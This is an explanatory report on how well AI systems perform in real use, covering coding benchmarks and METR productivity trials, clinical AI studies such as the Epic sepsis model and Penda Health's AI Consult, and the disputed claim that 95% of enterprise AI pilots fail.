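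In one FrontierCode task, the agent must route every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, so the task's author made this a blocking fault. The criterion is reasonable. Still, a maintainer who received this change would probably leave a one-line comment and merge the corrected version the same day, whereas the change earns no credit on the benchmark. FrontierCode measures whether the first version is ready to merge, which is a stricter standard than usefulness.

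Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on what an agent should work out for itself, such as the need to fix a reported bug in neighbouring code that has the same bug. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

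A change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so the share of changes that meet them all must be at least as high as the score, and is probably higher. These figures therefore don't measure the share of changes fit to merge, and 49.1% is not comparable with METR's acceptance rates.

How good a model looks also depends heavily on the benchmark. The table gives three models' scores on five coding tests. The scores come from the FrontierCode 2.0 launch and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which presents the company's own coding model.

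| Test | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 scores about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the first three rows and costs far less, but it scores roughly half as much on the last two. When most models do well on a test, small leads on it are weak evidence that one model is better. Which rows matter depends on the work. The first rows suggest that the cheaper model may be nearly as good for small, well-described jobs.

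Cognition has an interest in customers trusting its benchmark, and its own model, SWE-2, competes on it. It is somewhat reassuring that SWE-2 fell from third of eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that rates the quality of benchmarks, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and labels Cognition's benchmark "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

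### Do programmers finish sooner with AI?

A firm can't tell from any of these scores whether AI will save its programmers time, because programmers choose their own tasks, correct the agent as it works and check its output. The most direct evidence comes from randomised trials. METR ran one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

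The slowdown surprised many experts, since the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks its later study with maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If many changes pass the tests but are not fit to merge, somebody has to find and fix the problems.

Agents have changed a great deal since that trial. METR began a second one in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR nevertheless believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial's figures understate the effect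 because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment.

An invented example shows how this happens. Ana and Ben each have 100 tasks, which take ten hours on average without AI. AI halves the time on all of Ben's tasks but only 40 of Ana's, and makes no difference to her other 60.

| What happens | Time saving the trial would measure |
|---|---|
| Both take part and submit every task | 35% |
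| Ben refuses to join, because he would have to do half his work without AI | 20% |
| Ana also holds back 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps her | 12.5% |
| Ana also abandons some long tasks that she has to do without AI, so that the average for finished tasks in that group falls from 10 hours to 9.5 | 8% |

Randomisation doesn't help with any of this. It makes the comparison fair for the tasks that go into the draw, but Ben's tasks and 20 of Ana's never do, and the last step removes tasks after the draw.

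All of these things happened in METR's trial, to an unknown extent. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One said they avoided submitting work that would take them two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

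The argument that the trial understates the benefit depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. In 2025 they were wrong about whether it was helping them at all, and a developer who refuses to work without AI may do so because it makes the work more pleasant. If developers' guesses bore no relation to the truth, the tasks they held back would be much like those they submitted, and the estimate would be less precise but not biased.

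In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a little evidence that developers' predictions have some value. Before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, developers had predicted how long it would take with and without AI. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD tried several thresholds and looked for one that gave a large difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

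TFD then made a rough correction for missing tasks and developers, which raised the overall time saving from the 6% in the data to about 20%. It assumed that half the tasks were missing and resembled those with the larger predicted savings, and that half the developers were missing and resembled the one with the largest estimated saving, 25%. TFD offers the 20% figure as an illustration, not a best guess. The saving could be higher, because a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two saves 90%, far more than TFD assumed for any of the missing work.

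It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Developers who ran several agents at once found it difficult to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task. Another possible bias could instead overstate the benefit of AI, because developers who have got used to agents may now be slower without them than they were before, and the effect of that lost practice would be counted as a benefit.

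METR has considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to sort tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more developers in the study.

### From more code to more software

Companies can avoid the refusal problem by looking at what their programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise.

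AI adoption explains only some of this. In one of the statistical models, a developer's monthly count of merged requests rose by about 27% on adopting AI and kept rising as the developer used AI more. But improved AI models reached everyone at the firm at about the same time, so He and colleagues can't separate the effect of those improvements from that of anything else that changed that month. Their estimate probably understates AI's contribution to the steep rise in early 2026.

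Pull requests are also easy to inflate, since a developer told to double them can split one change into two. The steady rate of reversals suggests that the extra changes did no noticeable harm, but a firm can keep code for years without getting any use out of it. While pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, spending on AI tools per request rose more than tenfold, and that figure excludes one of the main tools and all the time people spent on review.

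Review is a likely bottleneck, because an agent can write a change in minutes but a colleague still has to understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in more than 2,000 public AI projects. By the end of the period, at least 17% of them showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the requests without such traces, and in a typical period the rate for requests with traces was about eight points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the contributors with the most automated work, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. In early 2024, before these contributors used agents, colleagues had reviewed only about half of their requests, so AI can explain only part of the shortfall.

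After a change is reviewed and merged, the firm still has to test it, decide when to release it and find people who want it. A count of pull requests doesn't measure any of these steps, so a firm that doubles its merged pull requests may deliver much less than twice as much useful software.

### One company, very different success rates

Agents' success rates can vary as much within a company as between a test and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

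The type of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A plausible reason is that monitoring mostly means looking for known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be fast and fit into a large system that many other people are changing. An average over both kinds of work would be a poor predictor of success in either.

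On METR's tasks, public models succeed half the time at task lengths of up to 27 hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on work of two to four hours. METR measures length by timing people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates the effort involved, but a gap this large probably also reflects how much messier real research is than a task with a checkable answer.

OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, which can distort the trend in either direction. If they come to trust the agents with harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve. If they learn which jobs to keep for themselves, it will rise faster. The doubling between March and October is so steep that real improvement almost certainly explains much of it.

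These rates count a task as a failure if a person had to step in, even for a single correction. They also leave out cost, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In September, an earlier report in the series, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

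Tests at another organisation had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark scores. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee hours.

### Choosing a measure

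Someone who wants to use this evidence has to begin with the decision at hand, because each measure suits a different one.

| Question | Most direct measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new model better at well-described coding tasks? | A benchmark with sound automated tests and private tasks | Strict tests hide ability; lenient tests and leaked answers exaggerate it |
| Can its changes go in without more work? | Review by maintainers, or FrontierCode | A change that needs one small correction counts as a failure |
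| Do programmers finish sooner with it? | A randomised trial | The keenest users and most suitable tasks drop out |
| Does the firm deliver more software? | Releases over time | Other things change at the same time, and releases differ in size |
| Do customers benefit? | Use of the finished product | Demand depends on much besides the code |
| Which tasks can an agent do alone? | Success rates on the firm's own work, by type of task | Staff choose what to delegate |

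Many public arguments about AI and programming treat the answer to one question as if it settled another. The 19% slowdown occurred when experienced people used early-2025 tools on projects they knew well, so it is weak evidence of what an agent can now do alone. A benchmark score of 80% does not mean that a firm could hand over 80% of its programming. For a firm deciding how much to automate this year, recent success rates on its own tasks are probably the best guide, provided it also records the cost and the time people spend on corrections.

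## What happens when patients and clinicians use medical AI that passed its tests?

Nurses and patients usually have to act on a medical AI system's prediction before anyone knows whether it was right, whereas a programmer can run an agent's code and see at once whether it works. Two older systems, neither a language model, show how a good test result can mislead in a hospital or clinic.

### A sepsis alarm and an eye scan

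Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This result, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich).

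Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic's test was therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicts sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations.

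In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the new test supported the developer's results. Yet at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even a good model raises many false alarms when a condition is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. At that setting, the model would catch about 25 of them and also flag about 163 of the 959 without sepsis.

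These figures leave out the 10% to 30% of cases in which patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. The study also didn't test whether the alarms improved patients' survival. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Thai nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the system could in principle give in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. But Google had trained the system on high-quality scans, and it rejected more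 than a fifth of the nurses' images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

The darker, blurrier photographs are a case of distribution shift, and the rule for handling them made the problem worse. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. An accuracy figure for readable images leaves out these patients. If a system rejects a fifth of images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, it correctly reads only 72% of all images. The researchers later had specialists review rejected images before referring anyone (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

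The system remained accurate in live screening on the images it could read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of cases, while specialists who read the same images caught 84.8%. The study excluded people whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph. Greater accuracy would not have solved the problems with the lighting, the internet connection or the referral rule.

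### The Oxford trial

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to decide what to tell it and what to do with the answer, whereas the nurses in Thailand only had to take a photograph. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well 1,298 adults in the UK managed this.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. Three groups had help from one model each, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search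 engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
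| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants consulted them, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, and the participants named one in their answers at most about 35% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models, which implies a rate of roughly 45%.

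The first row may make the models look somewhat better than they were. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller for choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. Even when given the full scenario, the models alone were far from reliable, choosing correctly 56.3% of the time. Participants with a chatbot did about as well as the control group. The difference between Llama 3 alone and the people using it was small enough to be due to chance.

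### How the information got lost

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room.

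The second participant omitted the most important detail, but someone without medical training can't be expected to know which detail that is. GPT-4o's advice was also poor given the symptoms the participant did report. Those symptoms still fitted meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began before suggesting rest.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant later supplied more, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and steered the conversation back on course.

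Participants also had trouble telling the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

### Why simulated patients did not predict this

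Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it the scenario and told it to use everyday language, show no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or none did. This is probably because GPT-4o has the whole scenario and describes it much the same way each time. A real person may forget much of it, or ask only whether stress could be the cause.

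The simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. Simulated scores were weakly related to real people's scores for the level of care and unrelated for naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate relationship. Exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing questions about a condition, while the people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Nubank's simulated customers were more useful, but the bank used them to compare versions of one agent, which may be easier than predicting how often real people will succeed.

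### Would newer models do better?

The trial's main limitation is that it tested 2024 models on written scenarios. The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 each. A person in real pain can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to keep asking, but may be too frightened to describe the pain well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will do better. A model that asked more questions could prevent the omission in the headache case, but the user would still have to understand its conclusion.

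The evidence on newer systems is encouraging but much weaker. A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the 3/n rule, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that in more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions matched the diagnosis doctors eventually confirmed. Google's parent company paid for the study. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether a nurse or a questionnaire would have done as well.

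Language models may still be weak at interviewing patients. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models were rated higher than the clinicians for diagnostic rigour and for expressed empathy, but lower for interviewing. This fits the result of the Oxford trial, although that trial is also a reason to distrust simulated patients.

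A tool built for one purpose can decide for patients some of what they need to mention. Symptom self-assessment platforms usually ask structured questions, so the patient doesn't have to guess that a detail such as "suddenly" matters. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain after using one such platform and sought more appropriate care.

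### AI Consult in Nairobi

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health's AI Consult, a tool that patients never see. It uses GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship.

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's staff audited 100 of its responses, rated 85 good or outstanding and found none unsafe. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

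*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda therefore rebuilt the tool around the way clinicians work. The new version checks the record automatically whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red warning stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was of little use.

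Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging staff to use it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the problems it flagged.

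Reviewers who work from notes may mistake better notes for better care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which are especially hard to distinguish from poor record-keeping. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

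### The randomised follow-up

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital, a missed diagnosis or death.

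Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

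The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the care appropriate were higher with AI, by 74% for the diagnosis and 71% for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in several practices, including correct antibiotic use and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model, which excludes the system's other costs.

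Even trained clinicians left much of the advice unused. The experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert responses as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Better decisions may also have little effect on how most patients feel two weeks later. Many conditions in primary care get better on their own, as one of the trial's researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier study supports this explanation. Its figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet few patients in either study reported lasting trouble.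 Most of those errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within two weeks.

A serious error could be so rare that it barely affects the average. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician named Njeri describes a child whose condition she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Like a successful demonstration, the case shows what the tool can do but not how often. The trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths and linked none of them to the tool, but it was too small to compare rare harms or benefits reliably.

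### What differed between Oxford and Nairobi

GPT-4o was in all three studies, so the underlying model can't account for much of the contrast.

| | Oxford trial | Penda, 2025 study | Penda, randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Member of the public | Clinician | Clinician |
| What the model received | Whatever the participant typed | The clinician's record of the visit | The clinician's record of the visit |
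| When advice appeared | When the participant asked | Automatically, at each decision | Automatically, at each decision |
| Encouragement to use it | Instructions to consult it at least once | Active campaign by Penda | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Main measure | Answers about a written scenario | Errors that reviewers found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | Worse than control on conditions, similar on level of care | Fewer errors | No significant difference |

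Medical training alone is probably not enough to use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Fitting the tool into clinicians' workflow looks more important. The first version of Penda's tool gave good advice to the same kind of clinician, but only when they asked for it, and they often didn't. The effect of active rollout is less certain. The benefit grew once Penda promoted the tool, but engineers had also been improving it during the early weeks, and clinicians were getting used to it. The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Clinicians in the control group may also have picked up better habits from colleagues, or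 from using the first version in 2024. No study has yet varied the user, the workflow and the rollout separately.

A larger trial could settle whether patients benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If the true effect is the 23% reduction they estimated, a trial with the same assumptions would need more than 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting modest effects on hospitalisation or death might take more than 100,000. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it could find enough within months. It would be harder to get their consent, phone each of them twice and have physicians judge every reported failure.

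## How do organisations get AI agents to work in production, and how many fail?

Penda Health rebuilt its clinical tool because clinicians often ignored the first version. Some organisations give up on an AI project at that point, but nobody has a reliable count of how many. The most famous figure, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from a July 2025 report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

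### Where the 95% came from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Its main chart shows how far organisations got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
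|---|---|---|
| Investigated one | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted one | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented one | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the bottom right cell. It includes the 40% that never investigated a custom tool and another 40% that investigated one but ran no pilot. Only 20% ran a pilot, and about a quarter of those succeeded, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) points out. For general-purpose chatbots, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 80%.

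The definition of success was also demanding, because users or executives had to credit the tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss. Under a different definition in an appendix, a tool had to get beyond the pilot with measurable results, and the researchers looked at its financial return six months later. A refund agent that saved staff a few minutes a day might meet the second definition but not the first. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, objects that pilots with some benefit counted as failures.

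The sample is small. Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. If ten organisations ran pilots and those three succeeded, the interval for the pilot success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from the rest.

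Another pair of figures in the report is hard to reconcile with the 5%. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time, which would make the overall rate at least 33%. But a table labels nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments, in which case they don't measure how often either approach succeeds. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the report for giving no data behind its headline number.

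According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, so they also had an interest in the conclusion. They blamed failed projects on tools that don't remember or learn, and recommended agent systems, including NANDA, as the remedy. This is a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't prove their figures wrong.

### How "no return" became "never reached production"

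The 95% figure changed meaning several times, starting within the report. The summary states that 95% of organisations get "zero return", then that just 5% of organisations got a custom tool into production. A later passage gives the 5% as a share of custom tools, not organisations. Fortune (2025) publicised the figure on 18 August as a claim about pilots and revenue, and a second Fortune (2025) article the next day returned to organisations and profit. *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), an article on the IEEE Computer Society website, states without a source that 95% of pilots never reach production.

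| Version | 95% of what? | What didn't happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, opening of the summary | Organisations | Any return |
| Challapally and colleagues, main text | Custom AI tools | Reaching production |
| Fortune, 18 August 2025 | Pilots | Rapid growth in revenue |
| Fortune, 19 August 2025 | Organisations | Any effect on profit and loss |
| Chaney, July 2026 | Pilots | Reaching production |

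An AI agent can work in production without showing a measurable return. For example, a shop could rely on a refund agent every day for years without being able to measure the savings, because nobody breaks down its support budget.

Readers could not easily check any of this. Wiblin reports that when the first Fortune article went viral, people had to request the report through an online form. Fortune also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, instead of the report's 52 and 153.

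Enthusiasts can make the same kind of mistake. According to Wiblin's summary, over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used chatbots for work. The report's text says only that workers at over 90% of the companies did so, though one of its charts labels the figure as a share of employees. Either way, people were evidently getting some use out of AI that official projects did not capture, and only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription.

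### What other surveys found

Measuring a failure rate properly would require following every pilot in a representative sample from start to finish, with success defined in advance. The available surveys are narrower. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, found that 31% of the AI projects it studied were in full production, double the share in 2024. Some of the other 69% may still have been under way, so that figure is not a failure rate.

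McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) found that 88% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but most were still experimenting or running pilots when it came to company-wide use. McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents. According to *State of AI Report 2026* (Patangay, 2025), a software vendor's summary evidently updated since 2025, 44% of organisations were expanding AI across the company, up from 38%. But only 37% reported any positive effect on operating earnings, about the same as a year earlier.

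The 37% figure is much higher than the 5% figure partly because McKinsey counts any kind of AI and any gain, however small. Both figures depend on managers' own estimates of what AI contributed. It is fair to conclude that many organisations use AI without a visible effect on earnings, but the evidence doesn't support any particular failure rate for pilots.

### Agents that reached their users

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the projects that survived. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on the 86 whose agents were in production or a pilot. The case studies include agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, diagnose faults in computer systems, and move old code to new software versions.

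| Design or practice | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent mainly serves the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a response | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A language model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
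| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 15 of 20 case studies |
| The agent follows a workflow set in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 case studies |
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 14 of 20 case studies |

Most survey questions had far fewer than 86 answers because respondents could skip questions. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human evaluation, but with so few answers, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Pan and colleagues describe these teams as relying primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the answers don't show which one they relied on most.

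The teams without a benchmark still tested their agents by comparing versions on live users, collecting feedback and monitoring the agents in use. Building a benchmark was often impractical. Regulated fields had little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that customises its agent for every client would need a new test for each client. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money.

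Practitioners were mostly satisfied with the results, though people who build agents are not neutral judges of them. Only 39% of surveyed teams had compared their agent with an alternative for the same job, such as ordinary software or a person, and 83% of those preferred the agent. Interviewed teams often said that an agent taking several minutes was still ten times faster than the staff it helped.

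The study's main weakness is its bias towards successes. Pan and colleagues looked for agents already in use, recruited participants through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and could interview only teams whose employers allowed it. They present the results as evidence of how leading teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

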